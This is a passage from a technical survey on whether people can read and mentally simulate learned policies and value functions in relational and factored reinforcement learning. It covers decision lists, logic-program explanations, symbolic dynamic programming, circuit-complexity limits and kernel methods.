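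These tactics emerge when a program searches for the joint action with the highest value. They are easy to describe after watching the game, but they are not written in the value function. Three footmen with three possible targets each have 27 joint actions, four with four targets have 256, and five with five targets have 3,125. The program doesn't need to try them all, because the sum has local structure, but even the shortcut would be laborious by hand. A table over three units with five levels of health each also has 125 entries. Each entry has a description, such as the long-run value of having these two footmen healthy and this enemy nearly dead, so the function is largely decomposable. It is simulatable only in very small worlds, because inference takes more computation as the world grows, even when the table stays the same size.

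The method also requires the links between objects to stay fixed. That suits a computer network, but not the blocks world, where every move changes which block is on which.

### Decision lists with variables

A policy can avoid forecasts altogether and state directly what to do. Fern, Yoon and Givan (2011), in *Approximate Policy Iteration with a Policy Language Bias*, learn decision lists whose rules apply an action to any object of a certain kind. Their simplest example is a blocks world in which the goal is to clear every red block. A robot hand picks up one block at a time, and two rules are enough:

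1. Put down any block that the hand is holding.
2. Pick up any clear block that is above a red block.

Suppose $d$ is on $c$, and $c$ is on a red block. The hand is empty, so rule 1 does not apply, and rule 2 picks up $d$. Rule 1 then puts $d$ down, rule 2 picks up $c$, and rule 1 puts $c$ down. The same list solves the problem for a hundred blocks, and every word in it has a plain meaning.

In the formal notation, the condition "above a red block" is (on\* (on red)). Here (on red) is the set of objects directly on a red block, and on\* adds everything stacked above them. Because the star repeats "on" any number of times, "above" doesn't have to be supplied as a separate predicate. The language also has expressions that compare the current state with the goal, such as the set of blocks already in correctly built towers.

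To learn a list, the program starts with a random policy and very easy problems, each created by making a few random moves from a starting state and using the result as the goal. For each state it meets, it simulates every legal action followed by the current policy and records the total reward. It then builds a list one rule at a time, preferring rules that cover many of the recorded states and improve on the old policy's actions. Once the new policy solves 90% of the problems, the program lengthens the random walks. In a world of 20 blocks, the walks grew from 4 moves to 14, 54 and 334, and after eight rounds the policy solved all the test problems made from very long walks.

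Fern and colleagues print the learned lists, so one can compare their length with their performance on standard problems:

| Domain | Rules in the list | Test problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground logistics (road deliveries) | 5 | standard problems | 100% |
| Blocks world | 11 | 50 blocks | 100% |
| Coloured blocks world | 13 | 50 blocks | 95% |
| Freecell (a card game) | 38 | full deck of 52 cards | 0% |
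| Logistics with aeroplanes | 38 | 30 packages | 0% |

The planner FF solved only 28% of the 50-block problems within the 100-second time limit, but it solved all the 30-package logistics problems.

The two longest lists are the two that fail. Fern and colleagues attribute this to their policy language. A good logistics policy needs the set of packages on trucks that are already in the package's destination city, which the language cannot express for this domain. Without that concept, the learner adds one narrow rule after another to fit its examples. Readability and performance did not conflict in this experiment because both depended on having the right vocabulary, though five domains are too few to show that this holds generally.

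Some learned rules are easy to put into plain English. Two of the five for ground logistics amount to "unload a package in the city where it belongs" and "drive a vehicle to a city if it carries a package for that city". Others nest so many conditions that a reader needs paper to work out which blocks they describe. The direction of a relation can also confuse readers. In explaining their notation, Fern and colleagues write (gon⁻¹ holding) for the block that should end up under the one in the hand, where "gon" means "on" in the goal. The first rule of the learned blocks-world list chooses where to stack the held block, so it has to pick out that same block, but it uses (gon holding), without the inversion. The order of the arguments apparently differs between the explanation and the list, so a reader who follows the explanation will think the rule refers to the block that should end up on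 top of the held one.

The order of the rules matters too. Rule 2 in the blocks-world list has no conditions and makes the robot put down whatever it is holding. Alone, this rule would never build a tower. It makes sense only because rule 1 has already had a chance to stack the block where it belongs. To give the full meaning of rule 11, a reader must add that none of the first ten applies. Every rule also leaves out the preconditions of its action. When a rule allows several actions, the policy takes the first in a fixed ordering of actions and objects, so renaming the blocks could change the robot's next move.

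### The cost of matching variables

A lifted rule stays the same length as objects are added, but applying it can take more work. For example, a rule might start "if $x$ is on $y$, and $z$ is a clear block of the same colour as $y$". With ten blocks there are $10^3 = 1{,}000$ ways to assign blocks to the three variables, and with 50 there are 125,000. In the worst case, someone applying the rule mechanically has to check every assignment before concluding that the rule does not match.

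Checking in a sensible order usually saves most of this work. If the ten blocks form three stacks, only three are clear, so $z$ has three candidates. Three blocks stand on the table and the other seven each sit on one block, so there are seven pairs in which $x$ is on $y$. The reader then has 21 combinations to check instead of 1,000. A person looking at a picture of the blocks may see the answer at once.

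Other rules have no such shortcut. The rule "If five machines are all connected to one another, reboot one of them" is short and clear, but a network of 20 machines has 15,504 possible groups of five, and the rule doesn't indicate where to look. In general, deciding whether a rule with many variables matches a state is NP-complete. For a fixed rule, the work is polynomial in the number of objects, but each additional variable can multiply the work by the number of objects.

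Lipton's distinction between the size of a model and the computation needed for inference is especially important for lifted rules. Unlike a large decision tree, which takes longer to read than to apply, a lifted rule may take seconds to read and hours to apply. The number of rules alone therefore doesn't show how long it takes to apply them.

Restricting the language can reduce the reader's work. Most conditions in Fern and colleagues' lists describe a set of objects in terms of other sets, so a reader can work from the inside out without trying every combination of variables. To find the blocks above red ones, for example, the reader finds the red blocks and then the blocks above them. But the missing logistics concept seems to need a comparison that the restricted language leaves out, namely whether two chains of relations from the same package, one to its truck's city and one to its destination,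 end at the same place.

### What people learn from logic programs

A logic program is a set of lifted rules that can refer to one another. Some of its learned rules may define an invented predicate, a new concept that the learning algorithm introduces for use in other rules. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work by some of the same researchers, in which people classified new examples better after seeing a learned logic program. The paper suggests that invented predicates can supply useful abstractions. But an invented predicate has no meaningful name at first, so a reader has to infer the concept from its definition.

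Their own study asked whether such programs help people play a game, and whether they can do harm. A learning program produced rules for winning noughts and crosses as the first player. The rules rely on "pairs", meaning two marks of one player in a line whose third square is empty:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two, make a move that leaves you with exactly two pairs and your opponent with none.
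- To win in three, make a move that leaves you with exactly one pair, such that after a reply you have no pairs but can win in two.

Suppose X holds two opposite corners, and O holds the centre and a third corner. If X takes the last corner, X has two pairs and O has none. O can block only one, so X wins.

An earlier program had learned to win without the concept of a pair. Its rule for winning in two moves uses a double negative: make a move after which the opponent cannot win at once, and has no reply that leaves you unable to win at once. In the example, a person applying this rule would have to try four replies and up to three answers to each. The rule that counts pairs also picks winning moves, but it replaces this search with a single check of the eight lines. Ai and colleagues compare the rules by adding up the symbols in every fact that comes up while the program runs. A board position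 counts as 10, and finding a single legal move as 34. By this measure, the rules with pairs score lower than the rules that search for wins in two or three moves, but not for wins in one.

In three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, the explanations had no consistent effect. Many adults already knew how to play, and the middle-school pupils seemed overwhelmed. Ai and colleagues therefore used the Island Game, which has the same structure as noughts and crosses but looks different. Players win by controlling three territories on one island or three of the same resource.

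Participants first chose a move in 15 positions, five for each type of win. In training, they saw nine more positions, chose between two moves in each and learned which was right. One group also received explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers prepared from the learned rules. Everyone then answered 15 more questions, which were rotated and flipped versions of the first 15.

Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They analysed the 58 whose initial scores were close to average, with 29 in each group:

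| Type of win | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| In one move | No significant benefit |
| In two moves | The group with explanations did better than the other group ($p=0.028$) |
| In three moves | The group with explanations did worse than before training ($p=0.005$) |

They also tested students at the University of Bamberg, but the analysis included only nine, seven who received explanations and two who did not. The results were not significant.

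Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with two limits, which they call a cognitive window. A program does harm if it is too large for people to learn, and it brings no benefit if running it in one's head is no easier than solving the problem directly. The rule for winning in one move is short but saves no effort, while the rule for winning in two is short and saves effort. The rule for winning in three has seven parts once all its definitions are written out, and people seem to have learned only some of those parts.

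The two limits correspond closely to model size and the amount of computation needed for inference. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, a 2022 follow-up, traces this idea to the computer scientist Donald Michie, who discussed how the resources needed to represent a program and to execute it both affect human understanding.

The evidence for where the first limit lies is weaker. Ai and colleagues asked some participants to describe their strategies and estimated from the answers that the online group could handle two rules and the students four. They used these limits to explain the harm from the seven-part rule in the same experiment. A fair test would set the limit in advance and vary rule length for the same type of win, since winning in three moves is also harder in itself.

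People could also put little of the program into words in their written answers. Explanations had improved play for wins in two moves, but only 2 of 37 answers from the online group with explanations met the standard for a high-quality description, compared with 1 of 33 without them. For wins in three moves, nobody in any group gave a high-quality description.

The study tests simulatability only indirectly, because participants had to choose good moves after the rules were gone from the screen. Someone who can't remember a seven-part rule might still follow it correctly with the text in front of them. But an operator who has to act without the program at hand must rely on memory, and the study suggests that remembering only part of a policy can be worse than having no policy at all.

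## When a policy or value function is too large to simulate

Most people failed to learn the rule for winning the Island Game in three moves, even though it has only seven parts. Exact solutions to larger problems can have thousands of parts. Sometimes the value function is that long but the policy fits on a few lines. In other problems, neither can be written briefly.

### Recording only whether an action is optimal

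Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens, who described relational Q-learning in 2001, also proposed learning a P-function, which is 1 if an action is optimal in a state and 0 if it is not. The program learns a Q-tree, uses it to label actions, and then trains a second tree on the labels. They reasoned that this policy tree would usually be smaller than the Q-tree, because a Q-value also encodes the distance to the goal and the size of the reward there.

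The goal on(a,b) shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are in different stacks, that the move reaching the goal earns 1 and all others earn nothing, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. Three rules give an optimal policy:

1. If there is a block above $a$, move the top block of that stack to the table.
2. Otherwise, if there is a block above $b$, move the top block of that stack to the table.
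3. Otherwise, move $a$ onto $b$.

The rules work for any number of blocks, because every block above $a$ or $b$ has to move exactly once before the final move. If there are $n$ such blocks, the value of the state is therefore $0.9^n$: 1 when both goal blocks are clear, 0.9 with one block in the way, 0.81 with two, and so on. The Q-values follow the same pattern:

| Blocks in the way | Best move | A move that wastes a step | A move that adds a block in the way |
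|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The P-function is 1 for the best move in every row and 0 for the others. A tree for it needs only three tests, which stay the same however many blocks there are. The first checks whether the move lifts a block that is above $a$ or $b$. If it does, the second checks whether the move puts that block somewhere other than on top of $a$'s or $b$'s stack. If it doesn't, the third checks whether the move is move(a,b).

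A tree for the value function needs at least one leaf for each distinct value. With ten blocks, up to eight can be in the way, which gives nine values, and with a hundred blocks there are 99. A tree learned on five blocks, where at most three can be in the way, has no leaf below 0.73 for these states, so it cannot give the correct value of 0.43 when eight blocks are in the way. The labels "optimal" and "non-optimal" still apply with more blocks.

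In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman compare several ways of grouping states, including by their Q-values (as Q-trees do) and by their optimal actions alone (as policy trees do). In their example, a state has an $x$ position, a $y$ position, and a colour and a counter that each take $d$ values. One action raises the colour by one step, at a cost that depends on the current colour, and another raises the counter at a fixed cost. The Q-function therefore depends on the colour as well as on $x$ and $y$. The value of the best action depends only on $x$ and $y$, and the best action itself depends only on $x$. With $d=10$, each position has 100 combinations of colour and counter, which the Q-function has to separate into ten groups and the policy can treat as one.

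But Walsh and colleagues point out that a program can arrive at a suboptimal policy if it plans or learns values using only the features that determine the optimal action. In the example, someone can follow the finished policy knowing only $x$, but may need other features to work out a new one.

### Counting features and growing lists of cases

The value function in the blocks-world example can be written as $V = 0.9^n$ if the language includes a feature $n$ for the number of blocks above $a$ or $b$. This formula is shorter than the three rules, and each part has a plain meaning. The tree was long only because each leaf had to hold a constant.

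The reply is correct, but someone must first realise that this feature is the right quantity to count, which requires knowing that each block in the way adds exactly one move. The formula also takes more work to use than the rules, because a person has to count the blocks in both stacks, whereas rule 1 only requires checking whether anything is on $a$.

The same problem affects first-order dynamic programming, which computes value functions for relational problems without naming any objects. *Symbolic Dynamic Programming for First-Order MDPs* (Boutilier, Reiter and Price) describes states with logical formulas and distinguishes between them only where the value function or policy requires it. Its central operation works backwards from a condition that holds after an action to what must have held before it. For example, there is a box in Paris after a successful unloading if there was one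 there before, or if the unloaded box was on a truck in Paris.

Sanner and Boutilier apply the method to a delivery problem with boxes, trucks and cities. The reward is 10 per step while at least one box is in Paris. Loading and unloading each succeed with probability 0.9, driving always succeeds, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The solution is a list in which the first matching case applies:

| Case | Action | Value |
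|---|---|---|
| A box is in Paris | Do nothing | 100 |
| A box is on a truck in Paris | Unload it | 89.0 |
| A box is on a truck elsewhere | Drive the truck to Paris | 80.1 |
| A box and a truck are in the same city | Load the box | 71.3 |
| There is a box in one city and a truck in another | Drive the truck to the box | 64.2 |
| None of these | Do nothing | 0 |

The value of unloading solves $V = 0.9\,(0.9 \times 100 + 0.1\,V)$, because a failed attempt leaves the truck where it was. (These values follow from the stated probabilities. Sanner and Boutilier print slightly different ones for three of the cases, by at most 0.7.)

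The list is valid for any number of boxes, trucks and cities. A policy is not always shorter than a value function, since here neighbouring cases have different actions and none can be merged. The calculation starts with two cases, "a box is in Paris" and "no box is in Paris". Each of the next four backups adds one case, and later backups change only the numbers.

The list stops growing because no state with a positive value is more than four successful actions from the goal. If the reward instead requires every box to be at its destination, the value depends on how many boxes are still misplaced. Sanner and Boutilier illustrate this with values of 1, $\gamma$, $\gamma^2$ and so on, so a calculation with $t$ steps to go needs at least $t$ cases. If trucks can only drive between connected cities and the roads are unknown, the method may have to describe every possible road network, and the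 list can become infinite.

Even finite lists can be hard to read. Combining a list of 10 cases with one of 20 can produce 200 cases, and a theorem prover has to find the contradictory combinations. Sanner and Boutilier added rain, which affects how likely actions are to succeed, and then two types of box with different rewards. They solved both versions in under ten minutes, but the decision diagrams were too large to print in the paper.

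They suggest allowing values that depend on a count, a more general form of the blocks-world reply. The theorem prover would then have to reason about counts as well. In the meantime, they solve the problem for one generic box and average the resulting Q-values over all the boxes not yet at their destinations. This keeps the description short, but it doesn't guarantee the quality of the policy, and the reader has to repeat the calculation for every box. In a 2006 planning competition, a planner that used this approach did better than its rivals in the blocks world but worse than a simpler planner on a problem involving roads.

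### How each backup spreads dependence

Counting helps when only the number of objects matters, but in factored problems the value often depends on which variables are true and how they are connected. If a function depends on some set of variables at the next step, its backup depends on all the parents of those variables at the current step. So the value tree for machine 3's income could grow to cover all ten machines of the one-way ring in nine backups. In the two-way ring, where each machine has two neighbours as parents, this takes five backups. A network with more connections takes fewer still, even though each local table remains small.

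Koller and Parr argued in 1999 that although the exact value function loses the structure of the problem, it often keeps that structure approximately, as a sum of functions of a few variables each. The earlier SysAdmin example, where only machine 3 earned money, suggests why. The state of machine 2 changed the value by 0.43 after one backup, while the state of machine 1 changed it by only 0.17 after two. Discounting and chance both weaken the effect of distant machines.

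For a fixed action, the backup of a sum is the sum of the backups, so each term can be handled separately. Choosing the best action breaks this separation because the same action must apply to every term. Sanner and Boutilier demonstrate this with three yes-or-no features for the delivery problem: whether a box is in Paris, whether a box is on a truck, and whether a box is on a truck in Paris. Driving affects only the last feature, so the other two terms stay separate. Unloading affects all three, so the program has to consider up to eight combinations.

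### Factored problems with no compact policy

Planning researchers had long known that finding an optimal policy for a factored MDP is computationally hard. This left open whether a short optimal policy might exist but be hard to find. In graph colouring, for example, a three-colouring of a map fits in a short list, although finding one may take a very long time.

Allender, Arora and colleagues showed in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* that some factored MDPs almost certainly have no short policy. They measure length by the size of a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. A decision tree, rule list, decision diagram or neural network can be converted into a circuit without a large increase in size, so if no small circuit computes a policy, none of these forms can express it compactly.

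Their construction uses a game between Arthur, who can toss coins and make only quick calculations, and Merlin, who has unlimited computing power. Merlin tries to convince Arthur that a statement is true by answering Arthur's random questions, and Arthur then accepts or rejects the statement. Merlin can always convince Arthur of a true statement, but Arthur almost certainly rejects a false one, whatever Merlin replies. Such a game provably exists for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory but possibly in exponential time.

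Allender and colleagues turn the game into an MDP:

- The state is a complete record of Arthur's calculation, written as a list of bits. The starting state contains the statement to be proved.
- There are two actions, which send Arthur a 0 or a 1 when it is Merlin's turn.
- At other times the actions have no effect. Either Arthur tosses a coin or the calculation moves forward by one step.
- The only reward comes when Arthur accepts, which a single bit of the state records.

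This is a factored MDP of the same simple kind as SysAdmin. Each bit of Arthur's record depends on only a few bits of the previous record, so every variable has few parents. The policy takes Merlin's role, and its expected reward is proportional to the probability that Arthur accepts.

Suppose that a small circuit could compute a good policy for every starting state. One could use it in place of Merlin, play the game many times, and conclude that the statement is true if Arthur ever accepts. Even if the policy earned only a hundredth of the optimal reward, Arthur would accept a true statement at least once in 1,000 games with a probability of more than 99.99%. If the chance of accepting a false statement were $2^{-50}$ per game, the chance of doing so even once in 1,000 games would be below one in a trillion.

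Small circuits could then solve every problem in PSPACE. Complexity theorists widely believe this is impossible, although nobody has proved it. If it is impossible, then for infinitely many problem sizes, no polynomial-size circuit can compute a policy that earns more than a polynomially small fraction of the optimal reward. Under a stronger assumption, Allender and colleagues extend the result to exponentially small fractions. They add that Paolo Liberatore independently reached similar conclusions in 2002 by other means, but without the approximation result.

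The optimal value function can't be compact either. On Merlin's turn, each of the two actions leads to a single next state, so a small circuit for $V$ would give a small policy that compares the two states and picks the action leading to the better one.

In Lipton's terms, the theorem limits only the size of the model. A full tree over 100 yes-or-no variables can express any policy and needs only 100 tests per decision, but nobody could store its $2^{100}$ leaves.

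### Simple models with complicated value functions

The MDPs of Allender and colleagues have a compact transition model but no compact solution. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, directly compare how complex models and solutions are to represent. They consider constant-depth circuits, in which the number of layers stays the same as the input grows and each gate may take any number of inputs.

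In their introductory example, the state is a row of $n$ bits, and each action flips the bits in two chosen positions, or changes nothing if the same position is chosen twice. Over $n$ steps, the reward is 1 for each step that starts with all bits at 0. A small constant-depth circuit can compute the transitions and the reward.

Flipping two bits never changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so the reward can never be reached from a state with an odd number. From a state with an even number $k$, it takes $k/2$ steps to clear the row, and every remaining step earns 1. With ten bits, the value of a state with four 1s is $10 - 2 = 8$, and the value of a state with three is 0. A circuit for the value function must therefore compute whether the number of 1s is odd or even, which provably requires exponential size at constant depth. The same is true of a circuit for the optimal Q-function.

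Zhu and colleagues proved a similar result for almost all members of a much broader class of MDPs. They also trained neural networks on simulated robots, which consistently approximated the transitions and rewards more accurately than they approximated the optimal Q-function.

A function's exponential size in one language is a poor guide to how hard it is to follow in another. In the ten-bit example, a reader can easily count the 1s and apply the formula. Size also varies widely among forms that use only yes-or-no tests. To determine whether the value is positive, a decision tree needs 1,023 tests, while a decision diagram needs 19, because it only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even. The policy is also short: it flips the first two 1s, and if there are fewer than two, it chooses the same position twice.

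Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, also doubt that the gap found by Zhu and colleagues is significant, and they construct MDPs with larger ones. Some are based on 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a given logical formula. Others are based on the circuit value problem, which asks for the output of a given circuit:

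| MDP based on | Model | Optimal policy | Optimal value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | Small circuit of constant depth | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Circuit value problem | Small circuit of constant depth | Small circuit of constant depth | P-complete |

P-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time but probably not by shallow circuits. Feng and Zhong conclude that the model may be the easiest to represent, the policy harder and the value function the hardest. They find the same pattern for neural networks with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of units.

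The upper part of this ranking holds because, when there are not too many actions, a compact Q-function always provides a compact way to compute the policy, by evaluating each action and taking the highest-valued one, whereas a compact policy does not provide a compact Q-function. The claim about the model is less general, since an environment can have very complicated transitions and still have the same best action in every state.

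It is also unclear how much the circuit value result matters for a person simulating a policy. A shallow circuit is fast for a computer that can evaluate many gates at once, but a person evaluates them one at a time, so a circuit of 1,000 gates takes 1,000 steps whether it has three layers or 300. The 3-SAT result is more relevant because every known method for such problems takes exponentially many steps in the worst case, however they are arranged.

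### Worst cases and practical problems

None of these theorems implies that a particular practical problem lacks a short policy. SysAdmin, for example, is a factored MDP with a good policy that fits in one sentence. Researchers designed the hard MDPs to encode hard computations, and a factory or a computer network may have regularities that those MDPs lack.

The theorems rule out a general argument that a problem with a simple structure must have a simple solution. Even if the variables have clear names, each depends on only three others, and the reward is a simple sum, the best policy may be unreadable. Anyone who calls a solution interpretable because the MDP is factored therefore has to show the solution and say how long it is. This also applies to approximate solutions, since Allender and colleagues' result covers policies that earn only a small fraction of the optimal reward.

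"Compact" in these theorems also means polynomial in size, which is a much looser standard than a human reader would use. A policy with $n^3$ rules qualifies, but for 100 variables that is a million rules. A proof that a compact policy exists is therefore weak evidence that a person can simulate it, although a proof that there is none strongly suggests that nobody can read the policy in full.

### What a policy leaves out

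A policy doesn't show how much each state is worth, which matters because people naturally read only the policy when it is short and the value function is not. The delivery list, for example, contains the instruction "do nothing" twice. In one case a box is already in Paris and the state is worth 100. In the other nothing can ever be delivered and the state is worth 0. Without the values, an operator who sees the trucks standing still can't tell whether a box has been delivered or no delivery is possible.

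The row of bits is a more extreme example. From a state with three 1s, the policy flips two of them, as it does from a state with four. With three 1s, all actions are optimal because none can ever earn a reward, but a reader cannot tell this from the policy.

A P-function also gives the same label to every action that is not optimal. When both goal blocks are clear, wasting a step has a value of 0.90 and covering a goal block has a value of 0.81, but the P-function labels both "non-optimal". If the best move is unavailable, perhaps because a robot's gripper cannot hold that block, only the Q-function ranks the alternatives. An operator choosing between two jobs also cannot use the three blocks-world rules to tell which will finish sooner, because the rules give only the first move for each job, whether one block is in the way or eight.

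A person can work out the missing forecast in the blocks world by following the rules to the end and counting the moves, but doing this by hand is impractical in SysAdmin, where machines fail at random.

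## Linear features, probabilistic features and kernels

The blocks-world formula $V = 0.9^n$ is short because a person chose the right feature, the number of blocks in the way. When nobody knows the right feature, a program can generate many relational features and add up their contributions to a Q-value. Each feature may be easy to read, but the reader must also understand the sum. Glanois and colleagues rated two such methods "partially decomposable", along with a third that compares each decision with stored examples.

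### Sampled conjunctions and a linear fit

Walker, Shavlik and Maclin (2004), in *Relational Reinforcement Learning via Sampling the Space of First-Order Conjunctive Features*, build features by joining randomly chosen predicates with "and". One of their examples is

on(X,Y), color(Y,blue), above(Y,Z), color(Z,red)

which is true if some block is on a blue block that is above a red block. Their program starts from training examples that each contain a state, an action and a Q-value. For each action, with the settings from their experiments, it works as follows:

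1. Generate a random conjunction of at most three predicates.
2. Discard it if it is true in fewer than 40% or more than 80% of the training states.
3. Discard it if its truth value differs from that of an earlier feature in fewer than five training states.
4. Continue until there are 50 features, then fit a model that predicts the Q-value from them.

The program repeats this six times per action to get six predictions for each Q-value. It drops the highest and lowest and averages the other four, which stops one unlucky set of features from distorting the result.

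The test was Keep-Away, a part of simulated robot soccer in which three keepers try to keep the ball from two takers and earn a reward of 1 for every time step they succeed. A keeper with the ball can hold it or pass to either teammate. Walker and colleagues modelled only the two passes, using 600 features in all. A feature might be "some teammate is less than 5 units away and some opponent is more than 10 units away", which anyone could check on a picture of the field.

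The predictions were only slightly better than always guessing the average Q-value for the action, although the error fell steadily as the number of games rose from 200 to 400. The Q-values came from recorded games, and Walker and colleagues had not yet used the model to choose passes, so the experiment did not test the quality of a policy.

A regression tree sends each state to one leaf, but here many features are true at once. Because each feature is true in 40% to 80% of the training states, between 20 and 40 of the 50 features in a set are true on average. With a linear fit, a person checking one Q-value must therefore add between 120 and 240 weights on average across the six sets. The program could choose a Gaussian kernel instead, in which case the features would have no individual weights.

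### Weights that change sign

Even two features are enough to mislead a reader. Suppose that there is never more than one block above $a$. Let $f_1$ be the number of blocks above $a$, and let $f_2$ be 1 when $a$ is clear and 0 otherwise, so that $f_2 = 1 - f_1$. Here are three value functions:

| Value function | $a$ is clear | One block above $a$ | Weight of $f_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 - f_1$ | 5 | 4 | −1 |
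| $4 + f_2$ | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| $3 + f_1 + 2f_2$ | 5 | 4 | +1 |

They agree in every state, but someone who reads the weight of $f_1$ could conclude that a block above $a$ lowers the value, makes no difference or raises it. The expression $(5-t) + (t-1)f_1 + t f_2$ gives the same values for every number $t$, so $f_1$ can have any weight, and more data from this world cannot single out one weight.

Lipton calls the weights of linear models "fragile" because they depend on which features the model includes. In the example of vaccination and flu risk, adding a feature such as old age changes both the weights and the predictions. The blocks example is more extreme because the weights change while the function stays the same. Features that almost coincide cause nearly the same problem. The sampling procedure of Walker and colleagues accepts two features that differ in only five training states out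 of hundreds, and a fit can shift weight from one to the other with very little effect on its predictions.

The choice of weights starts to matter in a larger world. With two blocks above $a$, $f_1$ is 2 and $f_2$ is 0, so the three functions give 3, 4 and 5. Only $5 - f_1$ keeps falling, as it should if each extra block requires another move. A program trained on the small world has no evidence for preferring that function, but a person who knows the blocks world does.

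### Win and loss statistics in backgammon

A regression fits its weights jointly, so each weight depends on the others. Sanner (2005), in *Simultaneous Learning of Structure and Value in Relational Reinforcement Learning*, estimates each feature's contribution separately. The method is for tasks with no discounting and a single reward at the end, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so the value of a state is the probability of winning from it. To choose a move, the program compares the values of the states its possible moves lead to.

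With 100 possible facts about a state, a full table of winning probabilities would need $2^{100}$ entries. A naive Bayes network assumes that the facts are independent of one another once the outcome is known. It needs only 201 numbers: how often each fact is true in won games, how often it is true in lost games, and how often the program wins. The program updates these frequencies after every game. The logarithm of the odds of winning is then a sum over the facts that are true:

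$$\log\frac{P(\text{win}\mid s)}{P(\text{loss}\mid s)} = C + \sum_{i \text{ true in } s}\left(\log\frac{P(f_i\mid \text{win})}{P(f_i\mid \text{loss})} - \log\frac{P(\bar f_i\mid \text{win})}{P(\bar f_i\mid \text{loss})}\right)$$

Here $\bar f_i$ means that fact $i$ is false, and $C$ is the same for all states, so the program can ignore it when comparing moves.

Suppose a piece on a certain point is exposed to attack in 20% of positions from won games and 40% of those from lost games. Compared with the piece being unexposed, exposure multiplies the odds of winning by $(0.2/0.4)/(0.8/0.6) = 0.375$. If the chance of winning would be 50% without the exposure, it falls to 27% with it.

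Adding another fact to the network does not change this number. In the blocks example, a block above $a$ would count just as much against the program whether or not the network included $f_2$. But overlapping facts can distort the total. If a second fact is true in exactly the same positions as the first, the network counts the same evidence twice and puts the chance of winning at 12% instead of 27%. A regression would get the total right by adjusting the two weights together, but neither weight would then mean much by itself.

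Sanner's program joins overlapping features to reduce double counting. It measures how strongly two features depend on each other given the outcome, and joins them if the better fit justifies the extra parameters. In backgammon, Expose(5,3,0,2) describes a piece exposed on point 5, with three opposing pieces ahead of it, none on the bar (where captured pieces are placed) and two within seven points. The program initially treats these four numbers as independent. It may later join the first two into "exposed on point 5 with three opposing pieces ahead", which is still easy to read.

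Sanner compares several programs by how often they beat Pubeval, a program that evaluates positions with a linear formula:

| Program | Training games | Wins against Pubeval |
|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon (neural network) | 1,500,000 | 66% (estimated) |
| Sanner's program | 5,000 | 51.2% |
| HC-Gammon (neural network) | 100,000 | 40% |

Training took less than ten minutes on a 1 GHz computer. The best network had only 240 features for a game with more than $10^{18}$ states. A person who spent 15 seconds on each feature could read them all in an hour.

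These frequencies are harder to interpret correctly because each one is an association between a fact and the result, and it depends on the policy that played the games. Exposed pieces may be common in lost games because exposing a piece is a mistake or because a player already losing has to take risks, and the frequencies are the same in both cases.

### Similarity to stored examples

Gärtner, Driessens and Ramon (2003), in *Graph Kernels and Gaussian Processes for Relational Reinforcement Learning*, represent each state and action as a graph instead of using a list of weighted features. Driessens, Ramon and Gärtner (2006) develop the method further in a journal article of the same title. For the three-block state with $b$ on $c$, the graph has a node for each block, one for the floor and one for "clear". An "on" edge runs from each block to whatever it stands on, and from "clear" to the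 top block of each stack. For move(a,b), an "action" edge runs from $a$ to $b$, and the goal on(a,b) adds a "goal" edge. The nodes have labels such as "block" but no names, so the same graph describes any three blocks in this arrangement.

A graph kernel measures the similarity of two graphs by counting the walks they have in common. A walk follows edges from node to node, and two walks match if they have the same sequence of labels. For a stack of two blocks that are not part of the action or the goal, one such sequence is clear, on, block, on, block, on, floor. If one graph has two of these stacks and the other has one, the sequence adds $2 \times 1 = 2$ to the kernel, multiplied by a weight that depends on its length. The program uses matrix operations to sum the contributions of sequences of every length without listing them. It then converts the result into a similarity between 0 and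 1, where identical graphs get 1.

The predicted Q-value of a new state-action pair $x$ is

$$Q(x) = \sum_i c_i\, k(x_i, x)$$

where the $x_i$ are stored pairs, $k$ is the similarity, and the program chooses the coefficients $c_i$ so that the formula approximately reproduces the stored Q-values. This is the average prediction of a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also gives a standard deviation for each prediction. A reader can therefore see how uncertain a forecast is, which an ordinary regression tree does not show.

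Suppose that the program has stored two pairs with Q-values of 1 and 0.5, and that their similarity to each other is 0.8. To reproduce both values exactly, the coefficients must satisfy

$$
\begin{aligned}
c_1 + 0.8\,c_2 &= 1\\
0.8\,c_1 + c_2 &= 0.5
\end{aligned}
$$

which gives $c_1 \approx 1.67$ and $c_2 \approx -0.83$. A new pair with a similarity of 0.9 to the first and 0.8 to the second gets a Q-value of $1.5 - 0.67 = 0.83$. The second stored pair has a positive Q-value but a negative coefficient, because it has to correct the overestimate that the first would otherwise produce. A reader could misinterpret its sign in the same way as the sign of $f_1$.

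The graphs and the stored Q-values are readable, but the program has no rule for when one move is better than another. To find out why it ranks one move above another, a person would have to compare two sums over the stored examples, and each new example can change all the coefficients.

In the blocks world, Driessens and colleagues trained the kernel method mainly with three to five blocks, with some guided examples using ten, and tested it with three to ten. The goals were to stack all the blocks, unstack them all, and put one particular block on another. They compared the method with a relational tree learner and a simpler method based on stored examples. The tree is the easiest of the three to read, but its learner needed the most experience. It took clearly more episodes than the kernel method to reach the same performance, although it processed each episode much faster. The kernel method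 did better than the stored-example method at stacking and about equally well on the other two goals.

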